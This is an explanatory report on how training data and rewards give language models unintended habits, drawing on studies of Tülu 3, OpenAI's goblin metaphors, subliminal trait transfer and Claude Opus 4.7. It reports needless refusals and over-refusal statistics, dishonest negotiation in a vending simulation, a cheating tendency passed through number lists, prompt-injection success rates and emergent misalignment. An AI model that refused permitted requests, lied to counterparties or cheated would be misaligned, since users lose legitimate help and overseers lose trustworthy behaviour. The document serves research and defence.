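A developer has to find a failure before tracing it to its source. Murray and colleagues built a tool called SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures) to search for such failures. It needs only a model's answers to prompts, so it also works on closed models.

1. The tester writes a rubric that describes a behaviour and when it is out of place, such as contradicting a user who is right.
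2. The program draws up to five attributes from a pool. An attribute is a short description of a prompt, such as "The query is in Russian". A language model compiled the pool from the prompts in Tülu 3's SFT data.
3. Another language model writes a prompt that has all the drawn attributes, and the model under test answers it.
4. A judge model scores the answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it breaks the rubric. Scores above 70 are for unmistakable failures. The judge has instructions to favour realistic prompts and surprising answers.
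5. The program keeps a list of the highest-scoring prompts. Each attribute receives a weight equal to the sum of the scores of the listed prompts that have it, and the next round draws attributes in proportion to their weights.

For example, an attribute that occurs in two listed prompts with scores of 90 and 80 has a weight of 170, and one that occurs in a single prompt with a score of 34 has a weight of 34. The next round draws the first attribute five times as often as the second. One prompt, a question about whether the model remembered Article 33 of China's Veterans' Law, scored 91. The model replied that this was a fabricated jailbreak attempt (a trick to get round its safety training).

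Each search typically tries 360 prompts per round, and 15 searches run in parallel until the scores level off, usually after 5 to 15 rounds. That comes to between 27,000 and 81,000 prompts for each model and behaviour, of which the researchers examine the best 75. The table shows what percentage of those 75 broke the rubric.

| Behaviour | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
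|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless code | 28 | 15 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 47 |
| Cold analysis | 12 | 91 | 39 | 63 | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Needless maths | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 13 |
| Wrong rebuttal | 52 | 39 | 9 | 23 | 12 | 13 | 85 |
| Needless refusal | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 13 | 100 | 97 |

These percentages are shares of the search's outputs, not rates in ordinary use. A figure of 100 means that the search could fill its list with needless refusals, but the model may still refuse fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests. "Cold analysis" covers answers that address the task but ignore the person. For example, Gemini 3 analysed code whose comments suggested that the user was in distress, and Opus 4.5 treated a message about a child locked in a room as a riddle.

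A zero doesn't show that a behaviour is absent either. GPT-5.1 has a zero for needless code, yet Murray and colleagues show it answering a list of everyday plans ("If it's sunny, go for a walk") with a Python program. Comparisons between models also need caution, because the attributes came from Tülu 3's own training prompts, which probably made its failures easier to find, and because Opus 4.5 judged at least some of the answers, including its own.

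The failures were reproducible. The researchers took the top 45 prompts from a search, reworded each in 20 ways, and sampled 100 answers to every version. Apart from the maths failures, average failure rates were in the tens of per cent, and rewording lowered them only slightly. When the Claude models ran with their published system prompts, which describe the intended behaviour at length, the failures became much rarer but did not disappear.

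### How TURF traces a failure to the data

A companion tool, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), works backwards from a failed answer. Beforehand, a language model writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every training response. TURF converts the descriptions into lists of numbers, much as Sentence-BERT does, and sorts the roughly 9.4 million prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups. Descriptions with similar meanings, such as "informal tone" and "casual register", end up in the same group.

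One judge model writes ten descriptions of a failed answer without seeing the rubric. A second judge, which has the rubric, picks the three that best explain the failure. Murray and colleagues split the work because a single judge that could see the rubric tended to write descriptions like "didn't follow instructions", which don't help in a search. For each of the three descriptions, TURF retrieves the 1,000 most similar response descriptions in the training data and counts how often each group of prompt descriptions occurs alongside them. The suspected cue is the feature of the failed prompt whose group has the highest count.

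In one example, a user asks the model to explain mergesort, a sorting method, in ten words or fewer and without code. The model replies at length with code. The feature "mentions a programming concept" had 847 hits out of 1,000.

A high count only identifies a cue worth investigating. It measures how common the cue is among prompts with similar responses, but TURF doesn't compare this with how common the cue is in the whole dataset, so a feature such as "asks a question" could score well for almost any behaviour. The count also doesn't measure what matters most, which is how often the behaviour follows when the cue is present. Showing that the examples caused the behaviour requires retraining.

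### The patterns in Tülu 3

Tülu 3 sometimes answers questions about language with code if the prompt uses elaborate vocabulary. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the training data, 85% of them in one coding collection, Evol CodeAlpaca. Elaborate vocabulary had 831 hits out of 1,000 for responses full of code. The roughly 1,700 coding examples with "elucidate" make up less than 0.2% of the SFT set, so even a rare cue can be a reliable sign of where a prompt came from.

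Another pattern comes from 220 prompts about Tülu 3's identity, which teach it that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) made it. The model sometimes says that Ai2 made other companies' models too. The cue, a question about who created an AI model, had 212 hits, close to the number of identity prompts. Lambert and colleagues may have made this error more likely by filtering out responses with information about models or their developers. The filter was a reasonable way to stop Tülu 3 from introducing itself as ChatGPT, but it would also have removed examples in which another developer made the model.

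Some patterns can be traced with a simple keyword search. Tülu 3 refuses many kinds of harmless questions about the iPhone 13, and a search of its training data found several examples that decline to give technical details of the phone. These examples were presumably meant to teach the model not to reveal confidential information, though the phone came out in 2021, well before the base model's knowledge cutoff of December 2023.

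Other examples are simply bad. When a parent asks how to encourage a child's love of reading, one training response begins a short story entitled "Alex's Literary Adventure". The data contains many similar responses, and Tülu 3 answers similar short questions with fiction about 8% of the time at temperature 1. These examples contain no narrower lesson that the model should have learned instead, so the only remedy is to fix or delete the responses.

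The most common pattern is harmless. Tülu 3 tends to end its answers to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct". The correlation appears in more than 100,000 training examples, and 93% of the responses to prompts with parts marked "1." and "2." include the phrase. The phrase does not affect accuracy, so benchmark scores would never have revealed it.

Murray and colleagues also found that Tülu 3 gives unusually short answers in Malay and Indonesian, and that it leaves out its usual introduction to code when the prompt includes the words "Write a Python function". It solves maths problems in a particular form when they include a long framing or a character's backstory.

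### Two patterns that lower test scores

NuminaMath-TIR accounts for 6.8% of Tülu 3's SFT data. TIR stands for tool-integrated reasoning, and 65% of the dataset's responses use sympy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so when it imitates these responses, it makes up the code's output.

The cue is LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. It appears in 23% of the NuminaMath prompts and 0.07% of those in the other maths collections. By these figures, about 99% of the maths prompts with LaTeX come from NuminaMath. To test the effect, the researchers took questions from another maths set, MetaMathQA, and added LaTeX without changing their meaning. Tülu 3's use of sympy rose by 50% (the paper's main text has "LaTeX use" here, apparently by mistake), and its accuracy fell because the invented outputs were often wrong.

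Tülu 3's data also include tasks in which the model extracts a fact from a passage. The prompts use phrases such as "You will be shown" and headings such as "Context:", and ask for short answers such as "YES" or "No". The researchers gave 1,500 logical reasoning questions from the BIG-Bench collection the same layout, but did not ask for short answers. Tülu 3 wrote 70% fewer tokens on average, often answering in one word, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, a model with different post-training, wrote about as much as before and lost little accuracy, so the new layout had not simply made the questions harder.

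The effect could also raise a model's benchmark score. If a benchmark happens to use a layout that prompts step-by-step reasoning, the model may do better on it than on the same questions typed by a user. Two models with similar scores could therefore perform quite differently in ordinary use.

### Removing and adding examples

To show that examples like these cause the behaviour, Murray and colleagues retrained models with different amounts of them. Their main test concerned CoCoNot, a collection of 10,983 prompts that a model should not simply comply with. Lambert and colleagues list unsafe, incomplete, unsupported, indeterminate and humanising requests (those that treat the model as a person) among its categories. In about 250 of the prompts, the user credits an invention to the wrong person, for example by asking when James Watt invented the airplane, and the response corrects the mistake.

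Tülu 3 learned to reject true claims in the same form. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replies that he did not invent it.

The researchers varied how many training examples rejected a false attribution and how many accepted a true one, then measured how often the retrained models rejected true attributions. Removing rejections reduced these errors, and so did adding acceptances. In every case, the models still rejected more than 90% of the false attributions. If that includes the models with the fewest rejection examples, most of the 250 may have been unnecessary.

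They also left out all of CoCoNot and then added different numbers of the invention questions. Leaving out the rest of the dataset lowered the background rate at which the models rejected true claims. CoCoNot's examples on other subjects had therefore contributed to the habit, and a developer who checked only the invention questions would have missed part of the cause.

Lambert and colleagues had also tested the safety data, including CoCoNot. When they left all of it out, the safety score of the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other scores stayed about the same. They concluded that safety data were generally independent of the rest. That is a fair reading of the benchmarks, but none of them included questions such as who invented the lightning rod. They also found that contrasting prompts, such as those in CoCoNot, helped to prevent over-refusal, but evidently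 too few of those prompts were questions about inventions.

A similar experiment on "I hope it is correct" gave a cleaner result. When the SFT data never contained the phrase, the model never used it, which rules out pre-training as the source. When the researchers mixed examples with and without the phrase, the model's use of it varied with the mixture. This fits the first section's account that SFT makes a model match the frequencies in its data.

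The model also rejected true inventions most often when the question came on its own. Placing other conversations before the question lowered the rate, even when those conversations showed the model rejecting claims. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to reject claims in short, isolated questions, and that any context made the prompt less like the training examples.

### Why later training left the patterns in place

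The released checkpoints show what happened to three of the patterns after SFT: short answers in Malay and Indonesian, Python code without an introduction, and maths solutions that follow a long framing. DPO and reinforcement learning strengthened some and weakened others but generally did not remove them, and the researchers found no way to predict whether a pattern would strengthen or weaken. The sympy habit also survived, although the last stage trained the model on maths problems.

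The design of that stage is a likely explanation. Lambert and colleagues gave a fixed reward for a correct final answer and nothing for a wrong one, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. A solution with invented sympy output earns the full reward if its answer is right. Under the formula in the first section, equal rewards leave the odds between two responses unchanged. Suppose half of a model's solutions to a problem use invented output and are right 60% of the time, and the other half don't and are right 80% of the time. If training kept only the correct solutions, in their original proportions, 43% would still use invented output.

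Later training was even less likely to change most of the other patterns. All the prompts in the last stage were maths problems or instructions with checkable constraints, so that stage didn't reward Tülu 3 for being right about inventors or the iPhone 13. The preference stage used a wider range of prompts, but 49% of the smallest model's pairs reused prompts from SFT. If both responses in a pair share a habit, the choice between them gives no information about that habit.

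The problem was not visible in the overall scores. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 31.5 after SFT to 42.0 after DPO and 43.7 at the end of training.

Later stages can introduce patterns of their own. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) examines the DPO stage of OLMo 2, another open model, and finds that a distractor in the prompt could make the model comply with harmful requests. It traces this behaviour to the preference data, where nobody had planted it. Filtering out the responsible examples reduced the behaviour by 63%, swapping their chosen and rejected responses by 78%, and removing the contributions of the problematic source models by 85%. Filtering left every tested ability intact, while swapping modestly reduced performance.

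### How far the findings apply to closed models

The searches show that closed models fail in ways that resemble Tülu 3's failures, but not that the causes are the same. Haiku's denials of correct sums closely resemble Tülu 3's denials of correct statements about inventions. Examples that teach a model to correct false claims are an obvious possible cause, but a reward that favoured corrections could have the same result, and only a developer with the data can check.

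Size alone is unlikely to solve the problem. The three sizes of Tülu 3 share the same SFT data, and all three learned the patterns the researchers compared, the smallest most consistently. However, Murray and colleagues tested only single questions and answers, traced failures only to SFT data, and did not include full reinforcement learning in their retraining experiments. A closed model with far more reinforcement learning might have lost many of the patterns it learned early in training and gained new ones.

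A developer can apply the same methods to private data. TURF compares written descriptions and needs no access to the model's internals. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) instead uses gradients with respect to the model's internal representations of a text, because methods that work with all the parameters are hard to scale to large models.

### Uniform formats and loss of variety

Some features are the same in every example a model sees, most plainly the chat template. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested whether the template itself narrows what a model writes. They gave five fine-tuned models, including Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint, the same tasks with the full template and as bare instructions. When they asked one model for 1,024 random news items, the bare instruction produced a mix of sport, health, politics and other subjects, while the templated one produced mostly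 science.

The story and common-sense tests measured how much ten responses to the same prompt differed in meaning, for each of 512 prompts, on a scale where 0 means identical. On one story-completion task, Tülu 3 scored 0.39 with the template and 0.56 without it. Across all nine tasks and five models, responses to the bare instruction were more varied in 41 of 45 comparisons. High-temperature sampling, which makes unlikely words more common, did not close the gap.

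The special markers were only part of the cause. Replacing them with meaningless ones increased variety only a little, and even the plain words "user" and "assistant" kept it down. Yun and colleagues suggest that the layout works as a cue for everything the model learned in fine-tuning, which fits the evidence from Tülu 3. A bare instruction looks less like the fine-tuning data, so some of the extra variety may come from the model behaving more like its base model, and other base-model behaviours may return too.

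Removing the template isn't a general remedy. When Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a model with different formats, keeping the same format in training and use mattered for maths and for following exact instructions, but hardly for factual questions. Lambert and colleagues compared five chat templates on an early version of their data and got average scores between 51.6 and 53.0, so the choice of template makes a small difference.

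The experiment concerns uniform prompts, but uniform responses reduce variety more directly. If every training response to a kind of request opens with the same sentence or has the same headings, the model reaches the lowest loss by always doing the same. The closing phrase in Tülu 3's maths answers is an example of this, and a reader would have to compare several answers to notice it.

### Auditing the mixture

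The patterns in Tülu 3 mostly come from differences between collections. Each NuminaMath example may be fine by itself, but LaTeX became a cue for sympy only because the other maths collections hardly used it. An audit should therefore cover the final mixture, after merging, filtering and resampling.

Reading a sample is not enough, because somebody who read 1,000 random examples from Tülu 3's SFT set would have a 77% chance of seeing none of the 250 invention questions. Listing cues and behaviours and counting how often they occur together works better. Cues include the language, length and layout of a prompt, its opening words, any unusual vocabulary and the collection it came from. Behaviours include refusing, contradicting the user, writing code, calling a tool and using a stock phrase. For each combination, the developer compares how often the behaviour occurs with and without the cue,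 and reads the examples where the two rates differ widely.

Many large differences will be legitimate. Prompts that mention Python, for example, should lead to code more often than others. A combination is dangerous when the cue should not determine the response and the data contain few or no exceptions. The invention questions lacked examples in which the model accepts a true attribution.

Developers can fill such gaps with contrasting pairs. For every question that credits an invention to the wrong person, the developer adds one in the same form that credits the right person, so that the answer depends on the facts and not on the question's form. Some coding requests should be in plain words, and some elaborate requests should need no code. LaTeX should appear in maths problems from several collections. A later section covers how many refusals to include alongside their harmless counterparts.

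If the behaviour is never wanted, contrasting examples do not help, and the developer should remove the examples that teach it. A model that cannot run Python should not learn from responses that depend on Python's output, and the developer can delete stock phrases and misplaced stories. It is worth retraining a small model and repeating the search after each change, because deleting one collection can turn a feature of another into a cue.

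The test that adds "please" to a refund request works for any suspected cue, as the LaTeX experiment shows. It should cover the checkpoint after every training stage, since later stages can strengthen a habit. It should also run with and without the system prompt, because a long system prompt can hide a habit that returns when another company uses a shorter prompt.

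## How goblin metaphors spread through OpenAI's reused model outputs

The habits in Tülu 3 came mostly from differences between collections of examples. A habit can also begin in a model and reach the training data through what it writes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a case, in which several generations of its models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors.

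Reinforcement learning produces huge numbers of scored rollouts. Developers can reuse the best ones as SFT examples for a later model, which is much cheaper than paying people to write answers. The later model then learns whatever those rollouts have in common, including things nobody meant to reward.

### The case in order

In November 2025, users complained that the newly released GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" and asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The post gives no absolute rates, so readers can't tell whether "goblin" had become common or was still rare. The increases did not cause much alarm at the time.

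References to the creatures increased again with GPT-5.4, and this time the staff found a pattern. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and the system prompt for "Nerdy" instructed the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Its rate of mentions per response was nearly 80 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

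People who choose a nerdy personality may also ask more questions about fantasy games, so usage figures alone don't establish the cause. OpenAI also used Codex, its coding agent, to compare rollouts for the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", which avoids this problem. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score rollouts with either word higher. The post does not give the size of the difference.

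OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. It then tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. The habit could still seem specific to the Nerdy personality if the starting rates were very different. In a hypothetical case where both rates double, one might go from 4% to 8% and the other from 0.05% to 0.1%.

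A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Other tic words it found were "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words, and filtered training data that contained them. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had started before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. Employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, bans goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The public saw this instruction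 before the explanation. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, it appeared twice in a prompt OpenAI had posted on GitHub earlier that week.

### What the evidence supports

OpenAI infers a feedback loop from these observations. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers mention creatures, so creatures become more common in rollouts. Some of those rollouts then become supervised fine-tuning data, which makes the next model more likely to mention creatures.

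The evidence is strongest for the reward's role, because OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks. The evidence that this reward also caused the metaphors to spread beyond the Nerdy prompt is weaker. Their rates with and without the prompt rose together, which is consistent with transfer, but another reward that favoured whimsy everywhere would produce a similar pattern. A training run without the Nerdy reward would have distinguished between these explanations, but OpenAI's post does not report one.

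The only evidence for the last step is that the creature examples were in the SFT data. OpenAI does not say how many there were or which model wrote them, and it published no ablation showing how GPT-5.5 would have turned out without them. It claims only that later training can spread a rewarded tic, especially if developers reuse the outputs. It also does not explain why the metaphors first appeared. A reward can only favour something the model already writes, and OpenAI concedes that the habit may predate GPT-5.1.

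An invented example shows what each part of the loop would contribute. A model uses a creature word in 1% of its answers. A grader accepts 60% of the answers with such a word and 30% of the others. Out of 10,000 answers, it accepts 60 with creature words and 2,970 without, so creature words appear in about 2% of the accepted answers. The developer trains the next model on these answers alone, and that model uses creature words at the same rate. Each round doubles the odds of a creature word. The last two columns show what happens if the developer fixes the grader after round 3.

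| Round | Biased grader throughout | Grader fixed, all data reused | Grader fixed, half the data replaced with creature-free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 4 | 13.9% | 7.5% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 24.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |

In this example, the grader increases the rate of creature mentions, and reuse only maintains it. Fixing the grader stops the increase but does not reverse it. If real training worked like this, reuse alone could not explain why GPT-5.5 mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4. The faulty reward was presumably still active for at least part of GPT-5.5's training, which would explain the increase even if the SFT data contributed nothing to it.

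### Does a habit stay with its system prompt?

The goblins prompted an experiment outside OpenAI. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on answers that included the word "Goblin". They trained a separate copy of each model under each of 15 system prompts, then tested every copy under the other prompts too. They repeated this for three other behaviours, making 120 fine-tuned models in total.

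How far the habit spread to other prompts depended heavily on the prompt used in training. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", the Llama model mentioned goblins in 60.1% of its answers under that prompt and in 50.5% under the others. After training under a prompt for a playful mentor, the two rates differed by 61.9 percentage points, so the habit was largely confined to the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues compared the models' internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes a text) under each prompt with their activations under no system prompt. The more a prompt changed the activations, the less the trained behaviour spread, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

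This complicates OpenAI's account a little. The Nerdy prompt asked for something close to a playful mentor, and these results suggest that a habit learned under it should not spread far beyond it on its own. Reused rollouts would then account for more of the spread, especially if OpenAI stored them without their system prompts, because the next model would have learned to mention goblins by default. OpenAI does not say how it stored them. But the experiment used SFT on small models, while OpenAI used reinforcement learning on very large ones and did see mentions rise without the prompt. The comparison is therefore only suggestive.

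Zhao and colleagues also found a remedy that uses reused outputs. Before training, they collected the model's answers without a system prompt and mixed them into the goblin data. The Llama model's goblin rate under other prompts fell from 50.5% to 5.4%, while its rate under the training prompt rose slightly. Reused outputs reflect how the model behaved when it generated them, so they help if they date from before the habit began.

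### Traits that pass through unrelated data

OpenAI could search for goblins because the word was there in the examples. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from another model's outputs even when the outputs never mention it. They called this subliminal learning. Their standard experiment has four steps:

1. A system prompt gives one model, the teacher, a preference such as a love of cats.
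2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers. A typical continuation is "654, 823, 571, 298, 436".
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. A second model, the student, starts from the same base model and receives ordinary SFT on the remaining lists, without the system prompt about cats. The researchers then ask it to name its favourite animal, in many different wordings.

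The student often names the teacher's animal, but how often depends on the training method. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, using Qwen2.5-7B and 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. When they updated all the student's parameters, it named cats 3% of the time. When they used LoRA, which needs less computing power and trains a small add-on instead of the original parameters, the student named cats 87% of the time with the smallest possible add-on. Each figure is a best case, measured at the learning rate (the size of the training steps) that transferred the preference most strongly for that method while the student still wrote coherent text.

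A large developer with a lot of model-written text can't rely on full fine-tuning to prevent this transfer. When Feng and colleagues trained on 500,000 different lists, they found strong transfer with full fine-tuning and with every add-on size they tried. Repeating 10,000 lists for 40 passes did not have the same effect. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had drawn a more reassuring conclusion from results like the 3%. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, they found that transfer peaked at a medium add-on size and vanished when they trained all the parameters. Feng and colleagues reproduced the peak and showed that it came from using one learning rate for every size.

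Nief and colleagues' other main finding does not depend on the peak. They trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, under a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. With that prompt, 97.9% of the student's answers mentioned wolves. The figure was 13.0% with no system prompt and 0.9% with Qwen's usual prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. A tester who tried only one of the other two conditions would have passed this model.

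### The shared base model, and the cause

Cloud and colleagues found that the preference passed between models with the same base but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers the explanation with the most direct support. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction. A system prompt about cats changes the teacher's activations much as a steering vector would, which slightly alters the probability of everything the teacher writes, including digits. The student can lower its loss on those digits by shifting its own activations in the same direction. If the student has the same base as the teacher, that direction also corresponds to a love of cats, a connection that the digits lack in a different model.

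Blank and colleagues tested this in both the teacher and the student. Removing the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer, and undoing it in the trained student removed more than half of the trait. They also tried 16 animals. For four of them, the steering vector produced no preference, and none of those four passed to a student. As expected, the effect failed between models, and a vector taken from OLMo made Qwen's biased number lists harder to predict.

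Other work has located the signal in the text. An early theory held that certain numbers are linked to certain animals, so that raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of, for example, "087". Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer still occurs without such linked tokens and depends on a few positions at which teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much more likely each token was under the owl preference than under a neutral prompt. On average, five tokens accounted for about 67% of the total difference in a sequence. This is compatible with the steering account, which concerns what the student learns from those tokens.

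A single steering vector does not fully explain how traits pass from teacher to student, though. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in phrases and had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student trained on these answers improved at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%, while the best steering vector they could find reached only 48.8%. In a comparable run, a control student trained on the untrained model's answers to the same prompts stayed at 26.6%. The researchers also used number lists to pass on a tendency to cheat at computer chess, which raised the student's cheating rate from 10.9% of games to 58.3%. However, this student learned from the teacher's probabilities for 32 candidate tokens at each position, which contain far more information than stored text.

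Traits tend to transfer more strongly when the teacher and student share a base model. Schrodi and colleagues, and later Feng and colleagues, reported weak transfer between different base models. However, transfer between families can be strong in a variant called phantom transfer, in which the teacher answers ordinary instructions and a filter removes every reference to a topic such as the United Kingdom. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that simple text embeddings, such as those from Sentence-BERT, still reveal the topic when compared with those of a clean dataset. Transfer across families may therefore mean that the text still contains a faint trace of the trait, which a better search could find. The trait is harder to detect when the student shares the teacher's base, which may be common when a developer reuses its own models' outputs.

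*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the usual teachers all favour the animal being studied, such as owls, so these experiments can't show whether the student learns to prefer that animal or only to mention it more readily.

### Labelling, comparing and filtering

A developer who reuses rollouts should label each one with the exact model that wrote it, the system prompt it was written under and the reward that selected it. The section on provenance covers the full record. If a team later finds that a reward was faulty, these labels let it remove every rollout that reward selected, including those that don't mention goblins. Which model wrote the answers can matter even when the prompts are the same. In a control experiment in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), mixing in answers written by Qwen restored a model's score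 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, but Claude Sonnet's answers to the same prompts did not.

To catch a tic early, the developer can give successive models the same prompts and compare how often each word and short phrase occurs. Keeping the prompts fixed rules out changes in what users ask about. The samples have to be large. If a word appears in one answer in 10,000, a rise of 175% means about three occurrences instead of one in 10,000 answers, which could easily be luck. In 100,000 answers it means 27 or 28 instead of 10, which is worth investigating, although a few of the tens of thousands of words will rise that much by chance. The developer should compare results for each system prompt separately, since an average over all of ChatGPT would have diluted the Nerdy figures. The developer should also compare word and phrase frequencies in the SFT data, sorted by the model that wrote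 them.

Filtering comes after the reward is fixed, because otherwise the next batch of rollouts brings the habit back. A word filter worked on goblins, or at least gave OpenAI something to remove, because the unwanted behaviour was the word itself. Even so, someone had to think of searching for pigeons and read the outputs that mentioned frogs. A filter that deletes every output mentioning trolls also deletes good answers about Norwegian folklore. For a word with legitimate uses, it is better to have a person or a model judge whether the user's question called for it.

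The same filter doesn't work against a subliminal trait. In Cloud and colleagues' experiment, the trait spread through number lists that had all passed a stricter filter. Such traits can also spread through ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models were trained on a biased teacher model's faithful paraphrases. Their preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 when its content contradicted the preference. Having a suspect model reword its old answers would therefore not remove the trait from them.

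It makes more sense to test the model that generates the data before it generates much. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) compared fine-tuned teachers and found that the strength of a teacher's preference explained 73.8% of the variance in how its students ranked. Testing only helps with traits that someone thinks to test for. Using a model from another family to generate the data should weaken subliminal transfer, but it brings in that family's habits, and the GPQA result suggests it can reduce ability somewhat.

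A developer with labelled data can also run the ablation missing from the goblin case by training three copies of the same checkpoint: one on all the data, one without the rows that contain creature words, and one without any rows from the models that had the faulty reward, with clean rows added to keep the sizes equal. If the second copy used fewer creature words than the first, that would show that the visible examples matter. If the third used fewer still, that would mean the word filter had missed something, either a wording that nobody listed or a signal that readers cannot see.

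## Ordinary-looking data that changed behaviour elsewhere in Claude Opus 4.7

Training a model on one skill can change its behaviour in another, and a word search, which could find goblins in OpenAI's training data, is no help in such cases. This seems to have happened with Claude Opus 4.7. The main source is a short passage in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model.

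### What Anthropic reported

Andon Labs, an outside testing company, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench 2 in which a model manages a vending machine business for a year. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, sets prices and tracks stock. Its score is its final bank balance. Andon Labs reviewed Opus 4.8's runs and found no clear instances of the concerning behaviour that Anthropic had described in other recent system cards.

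Anthropic attributes the difference to Opus 4.7's training in business skills and robustness against adversarial agents. It found that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", and removed it for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 did not misbehave in the simulation as Opus 4.7 had, but it did worse in business because it fell for scammers more easily and negotiated worse deals. Anthropic says it is working on training that would improve business skills while keeping the model's behaviour ethical.

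The phrase "contributed to" leaves room for other causes. Anthropic does not describe the training examples, say how it discovered the effect, or quantify how much dishonesty the training added. It also reports no ablation, and comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 would not isolate the effect if other parts of the training also changed.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) later described the case in more detail in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They refer to a business skill dataset that looked like ordinary post-training data and had no apparent connection to the effect, and they write that the dishonesty was discovered after deployment. Anthropic's passage includes none of these details. It mentions "training environments", which suggests simulated tasks with a reward more than a file of example conversations.

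If the training did consist of simulated business deals, the model may have got better prices by telling suppliers about rival offers that didn't exist, and a reward based on profit would have reinforced the lies. Someone reading those rollouts could have found the lies and been less surprised by the side effect. This is a guess, and only Anthropic has the data to check it.

### What changed between the two models

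The table compares the two models on Vending-Bench 2 and on prompt injection, an attack that hides a malicious instruction in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Lower prompt injection figures are better, and all of them are for models that reason before answering and run without Anthropic's additional safeguards.

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Does Anthropic attribute the change to the removal? |
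|---|---|---|---|
| Final balance, maximum effort | $10,937 | $2,992 | Yes |
| Final balance, high effort | $7,971 | $5,787 | Yes |
| Tool use: an attack works within 100 attempts | 6.0% | 9.6% | No |
| Coding: a single attack works | 2.3% | 7.0% | No |
| Computer use: a single attack works | 0.5% | 7.1% | No |
| Web browsing: a single attack works | 40.0% | 31.5% | No |

The removal may explain the weaker resistance to prompt injection, since the old training had covered adversarial agents, but the results are mixed. In coding, an attacker with 200 attempts did about equally well against both models (60.0% and 57.5%). Opus 4.8 did better in web browsing, but that comparison favours it because professional testers had developed the attacks against Opus 4.7. Anthropic also notes that Opus 4.8 less often mistakes harmless content for an attack, so some of the lost resistance may be a side effect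 of reducing false alarms.

Opus 4.8 also did better on tests of honesty. In one, it was the first Anthropic model never to pass on flawed results uncritically, and in another, its rate of overconfidence was a tenth of Opus 4.7's. Removing training that had encouraged dishonesty could well have helped, but Anthropic links the removal only to behaviour in Vending-Bench, and a new model can improve for many other reasons.

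### Emergent misalignment

The best-known demonstration that narrow training can have broad effects is an experiment by Betley and colleagues, first published in 2025 and summarised in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned chat models on coding answers that contained security vulnerabilities. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also gave toxic and harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment, and it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

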